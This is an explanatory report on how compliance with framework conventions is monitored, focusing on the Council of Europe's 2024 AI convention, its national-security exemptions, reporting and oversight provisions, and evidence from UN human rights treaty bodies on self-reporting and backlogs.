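# Monitoring compliance with framework conventions on artificial intelligence

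## What a framework convention is and how its effect is measured

A framework convention is a binding treaty in which states accept general duties and leave the detail to national law or later agreements. Governments tend to choose this form when they agree that a problem exists but not yet on what to do about it. The UN climate convention of 1992 commits them to prevent dangerous warming but left emission targets for later. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 commits them to act against smoking, and the Council of Europe's 1995 convention on national minorities commits them to protect minority languages and cultures by means each government chooses. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted another framework convention, the first binding treaty on artificial intelligence, human rights,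 democracy and the rule of law. Its monitoring rules are still to be written, and most of the evidence on which rules would work comes from older treaties.

A state becomes a party to a treaty and takes on its duties by ratifying it; signing alone is not enough. The parties then meet regularly as a Conference of the Parties, which oversees how they apply the treaty and can add to it. For example, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the tobacco convention's Conference of the Parties adopted a separate protocol against the illicit tobacco trade in 2012, and the protocol entered into force in 2018.

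### Why states prefer general duties to sanctions

Treaties bind only governments that consent to them, whereas a domestic majority can impose a rule on a minority. The governments that must obey a treaty therefore also write it, and the most reluctant of them weaken the standard. Lawyers call this the "slowest boat" phenomenon, as the legal scholar Raustiala notes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000). A general duty suits reluctant governments because it leaves each of them wide latitude over what compliance involves.

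Governments have a further reason to avoid voting for strong monitoring. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002) that a government which empowers a treaty body to examine other countries' human rights practices also empowers it to examine that government's own. Most governments want to avoid scrutiny of themselves more than they want scrutiny of others. Environmental law has also moved away from strong oversight. According to *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond*, a newer generation of treaties, including the Paris climate agreement, leaves out the enforcement elements that governments built into earlier regimes such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

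### The monitoring chain

Without a court or a sanction, most of a framework convention's influence has to come through monitoring, which has four steps. Someone must first obtain *information* about what a government does, then make an *assessment* by comparing that conduct with the government's duty. The result has to become a *finding*, a statement that the government falls short on a particular point, which others can read and cite. The finding may then lead to a *consequence*, such as a sanction, an offer of help, a domestic lawsuit, or bad press, or it may lead to nothing.

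A regime can be strong at one step of monitoring and lack the next. The world trade system's mechanism for reviewing each member's trade policy produces plenty of information, but according to a practitioner Dai quotes, the reviews do not attempt to assess whether particular measures conform to the rules.

Compliance and enforcement both failed under the naval arms treaty that the great powers concluded in Washington in the 1920s. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent and that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. American officials knew of or suspected some violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding.

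### Police patrols and fire alarms

In a 1984 study of how the US Congress controls federal agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of getting information about compliance, and scholars of treaties have since adopted the distinction. Congress can run *police patrols*, routinely inspecting agencies on its own initiative. It can also set up *fire alarms*, procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain when an agency harms them, so that Congress only has to respond. Fire alarms take little work for Congress because the people who are harmed do the monitoring.

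Dai applied the idea to treaties and asked why some have inspectors while others rely on complaints. Dai argues that this depends on whether the victims of a breach can easily tell that someone is harming them and who it is, and on whether their own government has a reason to protect them. These two conditions give four arrangements.

| | Victims can easily notice the breach | Victims cannot easily notice it |
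|---|---|---|
| **Their government wants to protect them** | Victims notice, governments complain (world trade rules) | The treaty organisation inspects (nuclear non-proliferation) |
| **Their government does not** | Victims and NGOs report (human rights) | NGOs must find the breach themselves (many environmental treaties) |

An exporter who meets an illegal import barrier notices it at once and has a government willing to take up the case. Nobody feels the effects of a secret weapons programme, but every neighbouring state fears one, so states pay the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect safeguarded nuclear facilities every six months. When a government violates the human rights of its own people, the victims know what happened, but speaking out may bring more abuse, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) do much of the work of exposing violations.

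This theory is about which arrangements governments will choose and pay for, and Dai expressly does not claim that those arrangements catch the most breaches. Under a treaty on AI and democracy, a journalist arrested by the police belongs in the bottom left cell of the table, but a voter secretly profiled by a ministry's software belongs in the bottom right, where no one reports a breach unless an outsider looks for it.

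### Why governments break treaties

Whether monitoring needs to be backed by punishment depends on why states breach treaties, and scholars have disagreed about this since the 1990s. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, argued that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time, and that sanctions play little part in this. They wrote that breaches are "not necessarily, perhaps not even usually, the result of deliberate defiance", and attributed them to ambiguous texts, governments that lack money or trained staff, and social or economic changes that nobody controls. They therefore considered sanctions the wrong remedy, as well as costly and usable mainly by strong states against weak ones. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency, since a government that expects discovery gains less from cheating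 even if it isn't punished. Others called this the managerial school.

Downs and colleagues accept the good compliance record but deny that it supports the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, counts about as few wrong notes in both, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, so a treaty's *depth* matters, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A high rate of compliance with shallow treaties is not evidence of how states would behave under deep ones.

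A model of tariff cuts makes the link between depth and punishment exact. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. Each would gain, for one round, by cheating while the other keeps its word. If cheating leads both to suspend the deal for *T* rounds, the deal holds only when

*g* ≤ *c* × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

Here *g* is the one-round gain from cheating, *c* is how much better a round of cooperation is than a round without it, and δ is the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so the bracket equals 1.85 for a two-round suspension of cooperation and 19 for a permanent one. As the agreed cut deepens, *g* grows faster than *c*. In their calculation, a 5 percent cut needs a two-round suspension to sustain it, and even a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

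Most of the historical evidence that Downs and colleagues present fits their thesis. SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. World trade rules and European integration grew deeper and acquired stronger enforcement at the same time. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they made real cuts without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that no longer existed. This is plausible, but it also makes their thesis harder to refute.

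Neither account fully fits a treaty meant to protect democracy. Lack of capacity can explain a late report or an understaffed regulator, but it is a poor explanation for a government deliberately using its power to weaken the opposition. The tariff model's remedy does not carry over either. Trade rules depend on an exchange of benefits that each side can withdraw, while human rights treaties, as *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains, create no comparable reciprocal interest. If one government spies on its opposition, another cannot punish it by spying on its own opposition. Both accounts do require someone to know about the breach before a state can be helped or punished.

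### Compliance, effectiveness and detection

*Compliance* is conduct that matches what the treaty requires, whatever caused it. *Effectiveness* is the change in conduct that the treaty or its monitoring caused. Raustiala illustrates the difference with whaling. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect and effectiveness was close to zero. Rules can also be effective when compliance is poor. Los Angeles has failed to meet American air quality standards for decades, yet its days above the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999, by the official estimate.

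A third concept, *detection*, means that someone able to act on a breach learns of it even though the government has not disclosed it. Evidence emerged only later that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its reports of whale catches, so the apparent near-perfect compliance was partly a result of false reporting.

Suppose that ten states join a treaty that forbids secret face recognition at political rallies. Eight refrain from using it and two use it anyway, so compliance is 80 percent. Seven of the eight never intended to use it, so the treaty changed the conduct of only one state and its effectiveness is 10 percent. Monitors expose one of the two offenders, which makes the detection rate 50 percent and the recorded compliance rate 90 percent. If better monitoring also exposes the second offender, recorded compliance drops to 80 percent although no government has changed its behaviour.

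### The selection problem

Measuring a treaty's effectiveness means comparing what governments do under it with what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers can instead compare parties with non-parties, or governments that report with those that do not, but these groups may have differed beforehand.

The bias can run in either direction. Some states wait to accept a demanding rule until they can already meet it, as Raustiala notes of the International Monetary Fund's rules on currency, and a naive comparison then overstates the treaty's effect because the good conduct came first. Repressive governments may also ratify for the diplomatic credit, and if enough of them do, the treaty will appear to cause repression. Reporting raises the same difficulty, because a government that files full and punctual reports probably has a better civil service, and perhaps less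 to hide, than one that files nothing.

Researchers look for situations that come closer to an experiment. When Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of drivers above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent within months, which suggests that the limit had restrained some people even though many ignored it. However, most of the fast drivers came from other states, and the new rule may have attracted them. Another method extends the trend from before a treaty and looks for a break afterwards. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* applies this method to world cigarette consumption to separate the effect of the treaty itself from that of the policies it recommends, many of which have worked well wherever governments adopted them.

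### What the pooled evidence shows

The broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties appeared in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined the existing quantitative evaluations in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies' results. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that qualified. Only about 82 of those gave enough detail for pooling, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as his co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

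Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst result and was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences afterwards. This is the selection problem again, and it leaves open whether the convention did any harm.

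The team also compared four kinds of clause in the treaties outside trade and finance: enforcement, complaints, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement clauses, which provide for a specific sanction or other consequence from a court, committee or similar authority, were associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a future treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. If they are right, almost every framework convention has poor prospects, since these treaties typically have monitoring but no sanctions.

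That conclusion is tentative for several reasons. The absence of a significant effect can mean that a treaty failed or that too few good studies exist, and Poirier and Hoffman allow for both. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, which grows with the size of the dataset as well as the size of the effect. Governments may also accept enforcement clauses only where they already mean to comply, in which case the clauses identify willing states but have little effect on what they do. The categories are also broad. An expert committee and a panel of other governments would presumably both count as oversight. Public criticism is harder to classify, because the team's advance plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming"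 as an enforcement mechanism alongside fines and legal penalties.

Other scholars are more hopeful about softer methods. Foster and Voigt (2024), in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*, argue that a treaty's own compliance bodies may be better than litigation at bringing conduct into line. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) had earlier made a more direct challenge, citing research in which reporting to human rights bodies is associated with better rights practices. That research and the findings of Hoffman and colleagues can both be true. Hoffman and colleagues asked whether treaties with a certain clause do better than treaties without it, whereas the research on reporting looks at governments that actually take part. But governments that take part may be the ones that were already improving.

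## The monitoring rules of the Council of Europe's AI convention

The AI convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) adopted on 17 May 2024, has none of the enforcement clauses that Hoffman and colleagues linked to better results. It sets only some of the monitoring rules and leaves the rest to the parties. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) describes how the drafters understood each article, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

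Most of the duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some goal. According to the explanatory report, a government can meet such a duty with laws it already has, and the measures may include non-binding guidance and circulars. The drafters also meant only to make existing human rights work where governments and companies use AI, not to create new ones. A country with good laws could comply fully without changing anything, in which case compliance would be high but the treaty would have little effect.

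### Whose use of AI the treaty covers

Article 3 applies the convention to what public authorities do with AI, and to private actors working on their behalf. The drafters read "public authority" to include every public body from ministries to municipalities, as well as private persons who exercise official authority, so a company that screens welfare claims for a city falls under the treaty. The convention covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The drafters distinguish these from simpler software that only follows rules people wrote, so a ministry's use of a hand-written points formula to rank citizens would probably fall outside the treaty.

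The hardest question in the negotiations was how to treat companies that act on their own account. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) describes how negotiators reached a compromise. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of delegates from national parliaments. The draft of December 2023 still included an option that covered companies and public authorities equally, but some negotiating states would not accept it. A drafting group open only to potential parties produced the final wording, which reached the plenary, where civil society observers could take part, too late for serious discussion.

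Under the compromise, each party must "address" the risks that private actors create and must declare how it will do so. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's substantive duties, to private actors as well, or take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the explanatory report, may be voluntary. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three such declarations. Norway declared in 2024 that it would apply the chapters to private actors, without qualification. The EU declared in May 2026 that it would do so through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems on the European market. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures but did not specify any.

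A monitor can compare the EU's conduct with the AI Act, a long and detailed law, but the EU's declaration can also be used to argue that the convention requires no more of companies in Europe than the Act does. Ukraine's declaration gives a monitor nothing to check until the country sends its first report. A party may amend its declaration at any time. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), an opinion on the draft treaty, called the separate treatment of the private sector a significant loophole and urged member states to declare that they would apply the convention fully to the private sector.

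### The exemptions for security, defence and research

Article 3 also frees a party from applying the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions and processes. The exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, regardless of who carries it out, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence service. The convention still applies to ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and to a system with both security and other uses when the government intends to use it for the others.

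The treaty applies when police use face recognition to find pickpockets at a demonstration. If the interior ministry classifies the demonstration as a threat to national security, the same surveillance may fall outside the treaty, which contains no procedure for challenging the classification. Ævarsdóttir notes that the line between law enforcement and national security can be unclear in practice, as recent cases of targeted surveillance with spyware showed.

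A party must report on how it applies the convention to public authorities and how it addresses private-sector risks, but it need not list the activities it has withheld under the national security exemption, or even disclose that it has withheld any. Other treaties still restrict such activities. The European Convention on Human Rights requires surveillance for security purposes to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights places similar limits on states outside Europe.

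The convention excludes national defence entirely, without the understanding about democratic institutions that accompanies the security clause. The drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding Statute. The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

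### The duty to protect democratic institutions

Article 5 deals most directly with democratic erosion, the gradual weakening of elections, courts, parliament, media or opposition by those who hold power. Each party must adopt or maintain measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to make democratic institutions and processes less effective or to damage their independence or integrity. The article expressly mentions the separation of powers, the independence of judges and access to justice. Parties must also have measures to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

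The drafters conceded that no agreed definition of "democratic institutions and processes" exists. In paragraph 46 of the explanatory report they offered eight items on whose risks from AI the parties "may wish to focus":

- the separation of powers between the executive, the legislature and the courts
- checks and balances between these branches, including effective oversight of the executive
- a balance of power between levels of government, where a country has several
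- political pluralism, which depends on free expression, association and assembly, independent media and a range of parties, together with fair access to public debate
- free and fair elections and other forms of civic and political participation
- majority rule that respects the rights of political minorities
- the rule of law and access to justice
- judicial independence

The list gives a monitor terms to use but sets no thresholds for applying them. For instance, it does not specify how much AI-generated propaganda would make an election unfair. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe recommended drawing more precise meanings from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

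Article 4, on human rights, requires measures to "ensure" a result, while Article 5 requires measures that "seek to ensure" one. Ævarsdóttir sees no reason to treat the two duties differently and would read both in the light of the treaty's purpose. Read literally, though, Article 5 would let a government that passed a sensible law on AI in elections answer any complaint by pointing to the law. If the government then broke that law, critics could fairly argue that it had failed to "maintain" its measures, since the treaty applies to its own authorities, but there would be no court or committee to decide the matter.

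### Risk assessment and complaints at home

Articles 16 and 14 could produce evidence about particular AI systems. Under Article 16, each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures depend on how severe and probable the harm is. They must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before first use and after significant changes, and take account of the people whose rights the system may affect. The drafters say a party may include access to systems for independent auditors and public reporting of harms. No article requires a party to send its risk assessments to the Conference of the Parties, so in practice they may stay with the ministry or company that runs the system.

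Each party must also "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so monitors will have no common list of forbidden uses against which to compare governments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, criticised the late drafts for neither prohibiting any uses nor setting clear criteria for doing so.

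The drafters wanted a uniform approach to risk assessment but also wanted to leave governments free to choose their methods. HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is meant to help make the approach uniform. The Council of Europe asked its Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which negotiated the treaty, to write it by the end of 2024. Ævarsdóttir notes that HUDERIA is not legally binding. Two parties could therefore assess the same system by different methods, reach opposite conclusions about its danger to elections, and both satisfy Article 16.

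Article 14 gives people affected by AI a route to a remedy in their own country. Governments must ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights reaches the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, the people affected. Those people must be able to complain to a competent authority. Each party judges which systems could have such an effect, and it may restrict the information for reasons such as public order and security. The remedies are for violations of human rights, so if an executive used AI to evade parliament's scrutiny of its spending, no individual would have an obvious claim, even though this would damage a democratic institution.

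### Reports to the Conference of the Parties

Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a party, and "periodically thereafter". The treaty sets no interval for the later reports. Each report must give details of the party's activities to apply the convention to public authorities and to address risks from private actors. The article does not expressly require information about incidents or harms. The Conference will have to decide the format and process for reports, including whether governments answer set questions, whether they publish their answers and whether anyone outside government may comment.

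Under Article 23, the Conference consists of representatives of the parties and has no fixed meeting interval. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments take the organisation's decisions. The Conference can exchange information, hold public hearings, identify problems in how parties apply the treaty, and make specific recommendations on its interpretation and application. These recommendations are not binding, but the drafters expect parties to take them into account in good faith as a joint opinion of all the parties.

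The treaty does not explicitly provide a power to review an individual party. Ævarsdóttir would have preferred that it did, but argues that the powers to identify problems and make recommendations are a sufficient legal basis. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention provides a precedent. Its text likewise only set up consultations among the parties to identify problems and exchange information. The parties then created a committee and adopted rules of procedure that gave it the power to assess how each article was working. That committee now sends questionnaires to governments and writes assessment reports from the replies. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who was unhappy with the draft AI treaty, also cites the cybercrime and data protection committees, which he credits with turning their conventions into global benchmarks.

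The precedent shows that a treaty that says little about monitoring can still support a real review, but it is weaker evidence that governments will choose one for the AI convention. Police forces chasing criminals across borders need other countries' cooperation, so assessing one another serves their own interests. Governments have no such shared interest in examining how others use AI in elections, and, as Dai observed, most would rather avoid scrutiny.

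The strength of the reporting system will depend on the rules of procedure, which the Conference of the Parties must adopt by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. The explanatory report defines consensus as a decision without sustained objection and without a formal vote, so a single party that keeps objecting can hold up a strong system. The drafters wrote that the rules must ensure effective follow-up, but they provided no remedy if the rules fail to do so.

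Voting after that first step is also unsettled, because the treaty does not allocate votes. The EU aims to have 27 votes in the Conference, one for each of its member states. If all 21 signatories ratified the treaty and each of the others had one vote, the EU would cast 27 of 47 votes, a majority. The other parties would have to accept this allocation, because the parties adopt the rules by consensus.

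### Oversight bodies inside each country

Under Article 26, much of the supervision takes place at the national level. Each party must establish or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance with the convention, and must ensure that it is independent and impartial and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A party can give the task to an existing body, such as a data protection authority or a human rights institution, or create a new one.

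The independence required of oversight bodies is loosely defined. The explanatory report requires "a sufficient degree of distance" from the executive and legislative officials whom the body oversees. It accepts several kinds of functional independence, including oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies" that assess or supervise AI. A unit inside a digital ministry could qualify if it had enough distance from the people who build and use the systems. The bodies oversee the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", meaning each country's own version of those duties. They need not publish their findings or send them to the Conference. During the negotiations, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer, complained that the draft lacked sufficiently robust and independent oversight at both the national and European levels.

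### What the treaty leaves out

The convention has no committee of independent experts to examine countries and no provision for country visits. It does not allow individuals, organisations or governments to bring complaints to an international body, and it sets no sanctions for breaches. Governments supply the information, but no one has an explicit mandate to assess it. The closest equivalent to a finding is a non-binding recommendation by the Conference of the Parties.

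A few clauses come close to providing these missing parts. The Conference may propose ways to draw on specialists, but it must submit the proposal to the Committee of Ministers, where states outside the Council of Europe are not members. Two parties that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, and can bring the dispute to the Conference only if both agree.

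Exclusion from the Conference's work is the closest thing to a penalty. The Conference may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles. It may take similar measures against a non-member state if the Committee of Ministers has ended relations with that state on comparable grounds. In both cases another body must first act on the state's general conduct, so a government could ignore every recommendation on AI and continue to take part.

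Adding the missing parts by amendment would be hard, since an amendment needs approval from the Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every party.

### What the Parliamentary Assembly proposed

The Parliamentary Assembly tried to strengthen the convention before its adoption. The Committee of Ministers sent the Assembly the finished draft on 20 March 2024, and on 18 April the Assembly adopted an opinion proposing eleven amendments. Six of them concerned monitoring or the protection of democracy. The articles that the ministers adopted a month later contain none of the eleven.

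| Subject | The Assembly's proposal | The adopted treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Name "free and fair elections" in Article 5 | Article 5 does not name them; the explanatory report does |
| National security and defence | Allow restrictions only where "necessary", and delete the separate defence exclusion | Exempts activities "related to" national security, and all defence matters |
| Bans | Require mechanisms for a moratorium, ban or limits | Requires parties to "assess the need" for them |
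| Domestic oversight bodies | List their powers, including investigating, acting on complaints and reporting periodically | "Necessary powers, expertise and resources" |
| Whistleblowers | Require parties to protect them | No article |
| Parliaments | Invite national parliaments into the follow-up, and the Assembly to take stock regularly | No article; the Conference may co-operate with "relevant stakeholders" |

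The omission of elections probably matters least, because an election is a democratic process on any reading of Article 5. The adopted wording on national security matters more, because it only requires a government to show a connection with security. A necessity test would require the government to explain why it could not protect the country while applying the treaty.

Three of the other proposals would have given the follow-up better information. Ævarsdóttir wanted the domestic bodies to write periodic reports that could feed into the government's own report to the Conference, and considered whistleblowers a source on misconduct by public and private users of AI. The committee that prepared the negotiations had recommended an article protecting whistleblowers, and earlier drafts contained one, but by the final draft only a mention in the explanatory report's commentary on transparency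 remained. Ævarsdóttir based the third proposal, on parliaments, on a clause in the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women, arguing that parliaments should have a visible role in following up a treaty about the effects of AI on democracy.

### Signatures and ratifications

None of these rules applies yet. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. At the start of September 2026, the latest change listed in *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, the treaty's record in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, was Albania's signature of 15 June. That brought the number of signatories to 21: the EU, fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and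 Uruguay. No EU member state had signed separately.

The EU was the only signatory to have ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five needed for entry into force but not towards the three that must come from member states.

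Some web pages report, contrary to the treaty record, that the treaty is already in force. Werner (2024), for example, updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* in August 2025 to say that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. The record shows that the United Kingdom and Norway had signed without ratifying, and that France had not signed in its own name.

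The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification came in January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May 2027. The Conference would have until the spring of 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure, and the first five parties would have to submit their first reports by the spring of 2029.

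## Reports that governments write about themselves

Monitoring of the AI convention will begin with the cheapest method, a report from each government on how it carries out its duties. The main UN human rights treaties have used such reports for decades. Committees of independent experts, known as treaty bodies, read them, and the committees' records are the best guide to what self-reporting can achieve.

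### From guidelines to follow-up

Under the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, a state must submit its first report within a year of joining and another every four years. In the table in the UN Secretariat's note *Cumplimiento por los Estados partes de la obligación de presentar informes* (2024), reporting intervals range from two years for the racial discrimination convention to eight for the covenant on civil and political rights.

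The committee issues guidelines on the form and content of reports, but many governments do not follow them. Officials, often in the foreign or justice ministry, collect material from the police, prisons and courts and write the report. The government sends it to the UN human rights office, which publishes it. The committee may then send written questions, and outsiders can submit their own information. In 2023 the treaty bodies received 97 government reports, along with 1,281 documents from UN agencies, national human rights institutions and civil society.

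The government then sends a delegation to answer the committee in person, in what the UN calls a "constructive dialogue". Afterwards the committee publishes its concluding observations, which note progress and recommend changes. Most commentators agree that these observations do not bind the state (Creamer and Simmons, 2015, *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*).

The torture committee also picks a few recommendations, asks the government to report back on them within a year, and grades the action taken. UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations and Reprisals* (2026) records that Jordan, Spain and Turkmenistan had sent replies and that 22 states owed one. The committee gave no grades of A (recommendation largely carried out), five of B2 (first steps taken) and eight of C (no action, or action that did not address the problem).

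Several committees now offer a simplified procedure in which they send their questions first and the government's answers serve as its report. This saves a stage and lets the committee choose the subjects, so if a government doesn't answer a question about its prisons, for example, the omission is visible.

Article 24 of the AI convention covers only the submission of a report. If the parties want written questions, a dialogue, published findings and follow-up, they would have to add them through the rules of procedure.

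### Late and missing reports

At the end of 2023, 143 of the 197 parties to the UN treaties, or 73 percent, had at least one overdue report. Of the 483 overdue reports, 208 were first reports that 83 parties had never sent. The number of parties with nothing overdue had risen from 37 to 54 in a year, after staying between 25 and 37 since 2015. These figures understate late reporting, because a report stops counting as overdue once it arrives, even if it is years late.

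The torture convention has had particular trouble with late and missing reports. In June 2011, according to Creamer and Simmons, 30 of its 147 parties had not sent a first report, and Somalia's was twenty years late. They found that 122 parties had between one and five periodic reports outstanding.

At the end of 2023, Norway and Sweden had no overdue reports, and neither did Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Belarus, Russia or Turkmenistan. Australia, Denmark, Germany, Ireland and Italy each had a periodic report overdue. Punctuality reveals little about how a government treats its people. If the Conference of the Parties measured compliance with the AI convention by the number of reports received, it would mostly be measuring how well organised ministries are.

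Reporting on arms sales has a similar record. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) shows that 61 percent of the parties required to report their 2025 imports and exports under the Arms Trade Treaty had done so by late August 2026. Of the 94 first reports submitted since the treaty began, 23 were not public. The AI convention does not expressly require publication either, and governments could easily argue for secrecy where a report touches on policing.

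### Evasive and purely legal reports

A report can be on time and follow the guidelines but still disclose nothing. Critics have long complained that governments answer selectively, ignore a committee's earlier concerns, or copy out laws instead of describing practice. Creamer and Simmons write that the United States has often filled its reports with long extracts from legislation and official policy. Committee members have limited means of checking what governments report, and officials presumably know this.

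Creamer and Simmons scored every report that governments had sent to the torture committee since it began work. Reports scored higher if they openly recognised shortcomings and addressed the committee's previous observations. The score does not measure accuracy, and unlike the usual human rights indexes, it rises when a government admits to more failures.

Different factors predicted whether governments submitted reports and how good those reports were. Governments were more likely to submit a report when their neighbours did, when they had the administrative capacity, particularly a national human rights institution, and when they showed more commitment to human rights generally. More democratic governments wrote more thorough and candid reports. New democracies were especially responsive to the committee, although they were less likely than stable regimes to submit a report.

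Self-reporting is an awkward fit for a treaty about democratic erosion, because the governments most likely to use AI against their opponents are also likely to write the least candid reports, even if they may well send them on time. Reports that only describe laws would also be harder to fault under the AI convention than under the torture convention. Torture is a practice, so a copy of the penal code is plainly an incomplete answer, but Article 5 of the AI convention requires measures, and statutes are measures.

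### The backlog and the UN's shortage of money

Reports that governments do submit go into a backlog. In early 2020, according to the Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* (2020), 183 reports awaited review, about 70 weeks of work. If governments had also submitted the 569 reports that were overdue, they would have added some 219 weeks to the backlog, making it about four times as long.

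In one extreme case, as of September 2025 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) had still not examined a document that Afghanistan submitted in 2019. The document combined fifteen periodic reports, the oldest due in 1986, and the government that wrote it fell in 2021.

The queue has since grown because the UN is short of cash. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO that follows the committees, reports that six treaty bodies each cancelled one of their three annual sessions in 2025, which postponed at least 35 reviews. According to the civil society statement in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), the treaty bodies lost 40 percent of their meeting time and roughly 30 percent of their reviews over the whole of 2025.

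In 2026 the treaty bodies again lost about 40 percent of their scheduled meeting time. They postponed 51 reviews and decisions on more than 100 individual complaints, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026). Clearing the backlog would now take almost four years, up from two in 2023, and the gap between reviews of a country could reach 14 years. The women's rights committee held only eight dialogues and had 31 reports waiting.

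The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the covenant on civil and political rights, lost a whole session in both years. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026) records that the committee adopted observations on five countries in March 2026 and that the covenant has 175 parties. At five countries a session and two sessions a year, the committee would need more than 17 years to review every party, compared with its official cycle of eight years.

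The treaty bodies have also lost staff. ISHR's *At a Crossroads* (2026) reports that 18 posts were cut, a fall of 16 percent from 2025. It also says that some committees have begun to opt out of the simplified procedure, reportedly because they lack the resources for it. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly amended a longstanding rule to ease the cash shortage, but severe funding problems remain, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026). According to ISHR, the draft resolution on the treaty bodies before the Assembly in November contained no new measures.

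Some committees are trying to work around the queue. In March 2026 the disability committee piloted a fast track for first reports from the least developed countries and small island states, according to the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. It scheduled the dialogue as soon as the report arrived.

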